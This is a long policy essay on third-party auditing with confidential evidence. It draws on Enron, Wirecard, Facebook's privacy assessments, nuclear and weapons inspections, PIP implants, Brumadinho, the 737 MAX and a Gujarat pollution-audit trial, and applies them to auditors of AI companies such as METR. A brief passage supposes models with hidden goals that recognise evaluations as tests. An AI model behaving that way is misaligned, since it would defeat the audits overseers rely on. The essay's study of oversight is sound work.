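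Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for work on Chewco and the chief financial officer's partnerships, so it was partly checking its own advice. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. The audit team overruled him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001 after Enron complained. In February 2001, senior partners discussed the chief financial officer's conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep Enron, and Andersen signed a clean opinion on its 2000 accounts the same month.

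Enron's share price then fell, and the Raptors ran short of money. Journalists and investors who bet against the stock had already been asking how the company made its profits. In August an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the partnerships. In October Enron announced a large quarterly loss and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. In November it erased nearly $600 million of the profits it had reported for 1997 to 2000, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

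As the SEC began to investigate, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but Andersen had already collapsed. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating the PCAOB to oversee auditors.

Better access might have exposed Chewco, but it would have done little about the Raptors, because Andersen already had the main facts and an expert who understood them. An AI auditor should therefore record its experts' objections and let anyone reviewing its work read them. Andersen's shredding of documents is also a reason for an auditor to publish a hash of its notes when it signs, so that any later alteration or replacement can be detected.

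### EY and Wirecard

EY gave the German payments company Wirecard clean audit opinions for every year from 2009 to 2018. Wirecard reported that much of its profit came from partners in Asia, which processed card payments in places where Wirecard had no licence. A trustee supposedly held Wirecard's share of the money in bank accounts.

The simplest check was to ask the Singapore bank for the account information. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had failed for more than three years to get it directly from the bank, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

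EY had received warnings about Wirecard. In 2016, an EY employee raised concerns about possible fraud by Wirecard managers. The concerns led to an internal investigation at Wirecard, but EY did not qualify its audit opinion. The Financial Times published doubts about Wirecard's accounts from 2015, and in 2019 it published internal documents that suggested staff had invented sales. Germany's financial regulator responded to the 2019 reports by filing a criminal complaint against two journalists at the paper.

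In late 2019 Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could neither confirm nor rule out that most of the partner business existed, because it had not received the evidence it needed. KPMG did not accuse anyone of fraud, but Wirecard's shares fell by about a quarter that day because investors understood that a company with €1 billion in the bank should have been able to prove the money was there.

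By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY contacted them for its 2019 audit, both said that the documents showing the deposits were false. EY refused to sign the accounts. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020, a week after announcing that the money was missing.

EY said this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries, which even a thorough audit might not uncover. But the fraud was exposed once EY got answers from real banks, which makes its earlier reliance on the trustee hard to defend, even though forged documents can fool an honest auditor. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

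### PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook

The Facebook case is closer to AI safety because it concerned a company's promises about how it would control a risk. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. It ordered the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC to do the assessments.

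PwC gave a clean opinion in its report covering February 2015 to February 2017, concluding that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. It judged the controls against "company specific criteria", which came from Facebook's own description of its programme.

In 2014 a researcher's personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends. Around 300,000 people installed the app, but it gathered information on as many as 87 million. The researcher passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules. The Guardian reported this in December 2015, well within the period PwC was assessing. Facebook asked those involved to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had, but it didn't tell the users.

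PwC's published report does not mention Cambridge Analytica. Because of the redactions, readers couldn't tell whether PwC had investigated the incident, judged it irrelevant or never considered it. Most of the public learned of the misuse in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told his story to the Observer and the New York Times.

A redaction also hid a warning from the public copy of PwC's first assessment, in 2013. PwC had tested how Facebook supervised two device makers that could access its users' data, and found only limited evidence that Facebook had checked whether they followed its rules. People learned of this finding in November 2018 through Senator Ron Wyden, whose staff had read the full version. It would have been highly material to a reader who wanted to know whether Facebook supervised outside companies. The redaction would have failed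 METR's test of whether a redaction strikes a reasonable balance between secrecy and the public interest.

PwC's tests may have been accurate within their scope. The researcher misused the data after it left Facebook's systems, so the controls Facebook had written for itself could work as described and still leave users exposed. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and changed the terms of the company's privacy assessments. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.

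### Warning signs in the three failures

In all three cases, the trouble lay with outside parties that the auditor barely examined: Enron's partnerships, Wirecard's Asian partners and trustee, and Facebook's app developers. An AI company also has outside parties that an auditor could overlook, such as a contractor that supplies training data or a customer that runs a model with its own safeguards. An auditor should find out which outside parties could make the claim false and contact them directly.

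Each auditor also signed after someone had raised a relevant doubt. Bass had objected inside Andersen, an EY employee had warned about Wirecard, and a national newspaper had described the Cambridge Analytica misuse. An auditor could list the serious public allegations it knew of when it signed, publish that list, and explain in a sentence how it investigated each one. Readers would at least notice if a well-known allegation was missing.

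A relying party should also be suspicious if the auditor got its decisive evidence from the auditee or from someone the auditee had chosen. Wirecard's auditor could have checked the company's cash by writing directly to the bank that supposedly held it. Andersen might have found the problem at Chewco by asking the lender what protected its loan.

These signs are easier to see in hindsight. Many sound companies also have complicated partners, critics and disgruntled employees, but people rarely write about the audits that went well. A warning sign should therefore lead an auditor to do more work, or a reader to ask more questions, before either concludes that the claim is false.

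### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Accountants mostly agree on what their rules are, even when they argue over how to apply them. Once investigators found the side agreement at Chewco, they could use the 3% rule to show that Enron's accounts were wrong. Auditors have no comparable rule for judging whether the risk of losing control of a model is low. Accountants are still working on criteria for AI, and NYSSCPA, the professional body for accountants in New York State, describes a report urging them to help develop these. The AICPA has backed a new assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A certificate for a business's AI agent could be useful to its customers even if it doesn't settle how to judge a frontier model's chances of causing a catastrophe.

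For now, many AI safety claims resemble Facebook's, because the company writes the policy that the auditor judges it against. A clean opinion then shows that the company followed its policy, and readers have to decide for themselves whether the policy was good enough.

Financial auditors can also get evidence from people who have no stake in the answer, such as a bank that can confirm how much money is in an account. A cloud provider can similarly confirm how much computing power an AI company rented. But no outside party keeps a record of whether a model has hidden goals, and even the developer may not know. The auditor has to infer the answer from tests that the model might recognise as tests.

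False accounts tend to be discovered eventually, because a company can't pay its debts with cash it has invented. The accounting profession can then study the audits that failed. A false claim about an AI model's motives might cause no trouble for years, and the first clear evidence against it could be the disaster it was supposed to rule out. AI auditors will therefore get much less feedback than financial auditors do on how often they are wrong. They could get some by having one team plant faults in a test system and measuring how many another team finds.

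The difference is smaller for accounts that depend on forecasts. Enron valued some energy contracts by estimating prices many years ahead, and an auditor couldn't look up those prices either. The methods of financial auditing transfer well to AI claims that are as easy to check as a cash balance, such as the one about agent approvals, but poorly to the claim that catastrophic risk is low. An auditor who covers both kinds of claim in one report should give each a separate conclusion.

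## How audits with private evidence worked and failed in safety

Safety inspections of nuclear plants, dams and aircraft are a closer parallel to audits of advanced AI than financial audits are. Inspectors have to judge whether a disaster that has never happened could happen, and people may die if they get it wrong. They also see designs and records that the owner wants to keep secret. Some of these schemes have a good record, but others have approved things that later harmed or killed people.

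### Secret grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards in addition to obeying the law. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

INPO inspects each site about every two years. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described a typical inspection in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). A team of about 20 people spent two weeks on data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks writing and reviewing the report. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection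 only. The team also watched the plant's operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the grade confidential. At a yearly conference, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

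This kept executives' attention on their reactors. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said in a Claims Journal (2010) article that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about some of its coal plants.

The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees the grades and charges less for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and would risk losing its coverage. If a major accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, US law makes the owners of every reactor contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Executives therefore have a financial reason to worry about badly run plants owned by other utilities.

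INPO can suspend a member, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a plant to close. INPO explains in a report published by the NRC that when it finds a violation, it first lets the utility report it, and makes sure the NRC is told if the utility doesn't. The NRC also has inspectors stationed at the plants. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that these inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation but could not keep a copy or use it as a basis for regulatory action. INPO argued that staff would be less candid if its reports became public, and that utilities would aim to satisfy the rules instead of trying to exceed them.

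INPO and the NRC worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. It sent more inspectors and more letters, but the NRC didn't order a shutdown until 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's private criticism had little effect until the regulator stepped in, more than two years after the first reports.

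### How much credit INPO deserves

A year after Three Mile Island, US reactors were running about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure was above 90%, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT research that credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

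INPO's effect is hard to separate from other changes. All the utilities joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Running time also mainly measures reliability rather than safety, because a plant can run smoothly for years while a serious fault develops.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, an essential barrier against a release of radiation. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The corrosion had developed over several years despite inspections by INPO and the NRC. INPO wrote a confidential report about the case, and someone leaked it that November, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

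The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism, and has questioned whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial. INPO's secrecy has also kept safety information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. In one case from 1990, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent its warning to the utilities. As a result, the public didn't learn that the problem might affect other plants.

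A good private inspector can also give the regulator a reason to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing something similar. In 2026 it was planning to reduce inspections again, and its chair cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify many of the changes. Meanwhile, only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

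INPO never publishes its conclusion about a plant, so it gives the public no attestation, and the public has to rely on ratings from the regulator, the NRC. For 2025, the NRC put five reactors in the second of its five performance categories and none in the three below. INPO is good evidence that confidential inspection can help companies improve, but it doesn't show that outsiders can rely on a confidential inspector alone.

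### Managed access to weapons sites

Weapons inspectors do have to convince outsiders, because other governments act on their conclusions. They often work under "managed access", which lets the host hide unrelated secrets while inspectors check a particular fact. Under a US federal regulation, officials hosting nuclear inspectors can remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes similar measures for Iranian military sites, including logging off computers.

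Suppose inspectors want to know whether anyone has handled enriched uranium in a missile workshop. The host covers the missile parts with sheets, and the inspectors wipe the floor and walls with cloths. A laboratory then checks the cloths for tiny particles of uranium, which can show whether the uranium was enriched without revealing anything about the missiles. This works because the evidence is separate from the secret. When the secret object is itself the evidence, as with a warhead, inspectors need something like the neutron test described earlier.

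Ordinary nuclear inspections used to focus on sites that countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Countries then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, this access includes short-notice inspections and environmental sampling.

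The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for "challenge inspections", which one country can demand of another. The host may limit laboratory tests to whether particular banned chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

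Nuclear inspections have produced findings that the host country didn't want. In 2019, the IAEA took samples from an emptied warehouse near Tehran and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared. There is much less evidence on how well chemical challenge inspections work, because no country requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles by 2023, but mostly through routine monitoring of sites whose owners had agreed to destroy the weapons.

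Critics point out that inspectors can only ask for access to places they suspect. FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the Iran nuclear deal, reported in 2019 that an archive seized by Israel identified Iranian facilities the IAEA hadn't known about. Some countries can also refuse inspections at certain sites on national security grounds, as PNNL's *Legal Foundations of Safeguards* explains. If a country removes the inspectors' cameras or breaks their seals, later visits may not reveal what happened in the meantime, according to The Conversation.

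An AI company could use managed access to support a claim about how its agents' actions are approved. The auditor could see when and on which system each action ran, and who approved it, while the company redacted the customer's text. Managed access would be harder to use for a claim about whether a model has hidden goals, because the model's design may be both part of the evidence and the company's most valuable secret.

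### Breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Under European law, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a certificate from an approved private certifier, called a "notified body", to sell its breast implants. PIP itself hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland (Taylor Wessing, 2017) and paid for its work.

TÜV Rheinland checked the design of PIP's breast implants and the company's quality-control system. It visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It didn't test finished implants or examine PIP's business records. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory and found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. By late 2013 more than 16,000 women had had their implants removed, according to Medical Xpress (2013), although health officials in several countries thought the silicone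 was not toxic and did not raise the risk of breast cancer.

An auditor might have found the fraud by checking the invoices. A hypothetical factory that sells 100,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If it bought only 10 tonnes, it must have used something else for the rest. An auditor could do this calculation without opening any implants, but would need the purchase records.

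The courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked. A French court held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports the firm's defence that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the EU's highest court found certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices. But Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) points out that the law did allow surprise visits. The EU court also left open whether certifiers could be liable to patients under national law.

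In 2021, appeal courts in Versailles and Paris reached opposite conclusions about the conduct of TÜV Rheinland, PIP's certifier. German courts consistently sided with the firm, in more than 240 decisions according to its *PIP breast implants* (2023). French criminal courts convicted PIP's founder of fraud and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of his victims.

TÜV Rheinland may therefore have done everything most courts thought the law required and still certified a fraud. European rules adopted in 2017 now require certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples.

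### The dam that TÜV SÜD declared stable

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn children. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale, which had hired and paid another German firm, TÜV SÜD. Four months before the collapse, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable despite documented signs of structural problems, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR is a human rights organisation that supports legal action over the disaster.

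Engineers measure a dam's stability with a safety factor:

safety factor = strength of the dam ÷ forces pushing it towards collapse

A dam fails when its factor of safety drops below 1. The target for this kind of analysis was 1.3, but TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09. If the engineers had overestimated the dam's strength by 10%, the true factor would have been about 0.99. With a calculated factor of 1.3, the same mistake would have left the true factor at about 1.18.

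The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that TÜV SÜD's employees noted the shortfall but used new, faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe. In a May 2018 email that investigators obtained, one of the firm's engineers wrote that the dam would probably miss the target and that, strictly speaking, they could not then sign the declaration. He also expected Vale to put pressure on them. Without the declaration, work at the mine would have had to stop.

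PIP's certifier never tested the product. TÜV SÜD did assess the dam's stability, and its files showed a safety factor of 1.09, worryingly below the target of 1.3. Brazil's mining agency relied heavily on signed stability declarations, and people living below the dam learned only that it was "stable". If the declaration had included both numbers, the agency or the residents could have asked why the firm had signed. An AI auditor should likewise publish the measured result and the threshold, and say whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the result.

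TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse and says its declaration met the standards of the time. State prosecutors charged both companies and 16 people in February 2020, but arguments over which court should hear the case delayed it for years (ECCHR, 2026). Hearings began in February 2026 and should continue until May 2027. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that the defendants include four TÜV SÜD employees and that the judge may send the case to a jury after the hearings. In Munich, about 1,400 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from the firm, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). The Munich court held hearings in May 2026 and plans to hear more evidence from technical experts.

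### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the plane was climbing too steeply, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the plane but delegated part of the work to Boeing under a programme that Congress required. Boeing employees known as "authorized representatives" checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that this created "inherent conflicts of interest".

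Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny of it. In 2016, one of the representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings, but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The FAA's own experts could not always make up for this, because FAA managers sometimes overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

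The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the plane "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and the head of the FAA denied that the certification system was broken, though he accepted that it could improve. The FAA had used company employees in certification for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. But it can fail badly if the company decides which parts deserve attention. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

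METR's embedded team at Anthropic could face a similar problem with the architecture details Anthropic withholds. Its members work for METR, so they have less reason than Boeing's representatives to keep quiet, but they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a withheld detail matters.

### Comparing the conditions

| Case | Surprise visits | Who could stop operations | Would rivals share the cost of a disaster? | Who paid the inspector | What the regulator saw |
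|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Planned visits, but NRC inspectors work at the plants | The NRC | Yes | All the utilities, through dues | Its own inspections and INPO's reports |
| Nuclear managed access | Short notice | No inspector, though the UN Security Council can impose sanctions | No | Member countries | Whatever the host did not cover |
| PIP | None | TÜV Rheinland or the French regulator | No | PIP | Too little until 2010 |
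| Brumadinho | Would have added little | TÜV SÜD, by not signing, or the regulator | No | Vale | Mainly the signed declaration |
| 737 MAX | Representatives already worked at Boeing | The FAA | No | Boeing | What Boeing and its representatives passed on |

Five cases can't prove which conditions matter most, but they do show that neither the power to stop operations nor surprise visits are enough on their own. In all three failures, somebody had the power to stop operations but didn't use it in time, because they lacked the evidence or were under pressure to approve. Surprise visits are valuable against a company that hides things, as PIP did, but TÜV SÜD signed even though it already had the number that should have led it to refuse.

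Industry funding doesn't always make an auditor fail either, since utilities fund INPO. But their dues depend on how many sites and reactors they have, and a utility with a bad grade can't switch to a more lenient evaluator. PIP and Vale, by contrast, each chose their own certifier. The next section describes an experiment in India that tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors.

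INPO's most unusual feature is that a disaster at one member's plant would hurt all the members. Each utility therefore has a reason to want inspectors to find the others' problems, even if they will look just as hard at its own plant. The regulator checks the whole group, which might otherwise agree to go easy on everyone. Even under these conditions, inspectors can miss a fault, as they did at Davis-Besse.

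AI companies meet few of these conditions. No developer is known to have agreed to surprise visits, although METR's embedded team at Anthropic partly substitutes for them because it can observe ordinary work. METR, SecureBio and Accenture can't stop a company from releasing a model. Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. Government testers in Britain and the United States see what the companies agree to show them.

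Shared liability is the furthest from existing in AI. AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's common accident fund, and even ordinary insurance is unsettled because insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly. If insurers cover these risks, they could charge less to companies with good audits, as the nuclear insurer does. But a company would still have little financial reason to care about a rival's safety.

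The leading AI companies are few enough to form their own INPO, but they compete much more directly than nuclear utilities, many of which sold electricity only in their own regions. An engineer on loan from one utility could inspect another's reactor without taking much of value to a competitor, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems could learn how to build a better model. The oil spill commission expected similar worries about trade secrets in offshore drilling, as well as about breaking competition law. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need permanent inspectors who work for none of the companies and can compare all of them. METR's embedded team is independent of the companies, but so far it works inside only one.

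## Keeping the auditor independent of the company it checks

When the evidence stays confidential, readers can't use it to check whether an auditor's conclusion is biased. Two auditors could read the same monitoring logs and sign different opinions, and a reader who saw only one opinion couldn't tell whether the auditor had based it on the logs or wanted to please the company.

An auditor can be biased without taking a bribe or lying. It decides how many follow-up questions to ask, how strongly to word a doubt and whether a gap is material. A slight preference for keeping the company happy can shift all of these decisions in the company's favor without the auditor noticing.

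### Ties that could soften an opinion

| Tie | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A harsh opinion may cost the auditor next year's contract | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Shares | Bad news about the company makes the auditor poorer | Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares |
| Free computing credits | The auditor would otherwise have to buy them | METR accepts free use of models |
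| Future jobs | People avoid annoying a possible employer | One member of METR's November team had declined a job at Anthropic |
| Friendship | It is hard to call a friend careless in public | METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees |
| Continued access | Without access, the auditor can't do the work at all | METR says that criticising redactions could affect its future access |

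The need for access is the hardest of these ties to remove. An auditor can turn down fees and sell its shares, but unless the law gives it a right to the evidence, it needs the company's cooperation. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's post about third-party assessment compared the auditor to someone whose sibling confides in them completely. Telling their parents about something serious would end the confidences, but keeping quiet would make them complicit. Shlegeris replied that Redwood Research mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI developers. An organisation in that position can criticise companies more freely, though it will usually see less of their confidential evidence.

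### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system as strict on paper, because an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

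Judging by their prices, many auditors didn't seem to be doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

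1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The colleges did not compete for these audits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

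Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from factory boilers), but the colleges found that 59% were above it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
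| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. The result is encouraging because earlier psychological research suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But assigning auditors at random also weakened their relationships with clients, so the trial doesn't show that good pay and repeat checks can overcome close ties.

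The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues think the rise was so small because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also influenced the average. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

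The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Under the new rules, reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could secretly top up a fixed fee if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still hire the most lenient firm, and an assigned auditor wouldn't take measurements that cost more than its fee.

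Repeat checks would suit an AI company's claim about agent approvals, because a second team can recount the missing approvals, but no measurement can settle a disagreement about catastrophic risk. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from and a regulator that punished polluters, disconnecting the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the study in the year before the trial. More honest audits of AI companies may have less effect if nobody acts on them.

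### Why an honest certifier may disclose very little

In 1999, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certifier with no competitors can earn more by hiding information than by revealing it, even if it never lies. Suppose sellers offer products with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only the seller knows a product's value. A single certifier can inspect any product if its seller pays.

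If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 pay for certification. Buyers pay $25 for uncertified products, which is their average value, so a seller with a $50 product nets $25 with or without certification. Half the sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

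Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. Every seller would pay up to $50 for the certificate, because a certified product sells for the overall average of $50. The certifier earns almost $50 per seller, about four times as much, and buyers learn nothing.

This depends on the certifier deciding what to disclose and on buyers assuming the worst about anyone without a certificate. Most customers don't yet assume the worst about uncertified AI companies, but they might if insurers or large customers started to demand an audit. AI companies would then want a certificate that everyone could get. Public criteria and rules about what an opinion must contain would stop the auditor from selling such a certificate. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can also lead them to reveal everything they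 know.

### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Lizzeri assumed the certifier could commit to honesty. In 2005, Roland Strausz studied a certifier that could take bribes but would lose the public's trust if it did. Such a certifier stays honest if its future business is worth more than the bribe.

Take a simplified case. A certifier makes a profit of $1 million a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. In millions of dollars, its future business is worth:

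0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ... = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

If taking a bribe would certainly end its business, the certifier refuses anything below $9 million. If competition cut its yearly profit to $200,000, its future business would be worth only $1.8 million, and a bribe of that size would be enough. Strausz concluded that honest certification needs high fees and tends to favour a single large certifier. Competition may therefore lead certifiers to disclose more but also make them cheaper to bribe.

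Confidential evidence weakens the protection that reputation provides. If a false opinion has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected loss from signing one is 10% of $9 million, or $900,000. The certifier's future business would have to be worth ten times as much to provide the same protection as before.

The incentive reverses if the client can dismiss the auditor for a bad report. Suppose the auditor's only client brings in the same $1 million a year. An honest but harsh opinion loses the client, which costs the auditor $9 million. A soft opinion has a 10% chance of being exposed and costs $900,000 on average. The auditor is therefore $8.1 million better off signing the soft opinion, even without a bribe.

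An auditor with more clients has more reason to be honest. If it has ten equally valuable clients, it loses one by being honest and all ten if someone exposes a lenient opinion. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 10%. With only four clients, the chance has to be above 25%. There are few frontier AI developers, so an auditor that specialises in them can have only a few clients. These figures also assume that the other clients don't mind a harsh report, but Duflo and colleagues point out that if companies shop around for favourable audits, auditors gain by building a reputation for leniency.

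METR takes no fees, but access to companies can influence an evaluator as money does. A nonprofit evaluator that values its access to four companies equally faces the same 25% threshold. Some of its staff may care too much about the truth to make this calculation, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejected Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Gyges argued that METR couldn't do a supervisor's job because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no power over the company.

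As evidence of personal ties, SE Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also said it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if the legal independence rules for accountants applied to its staff, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

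Gyges's financial argument rests on METR's free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars, and on its other funding, some of which Gyges traces to people who invested in Anthropic. These investors are the main funders of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR has since mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

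METR told the press it had about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them directly evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people and can dismiss METR. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

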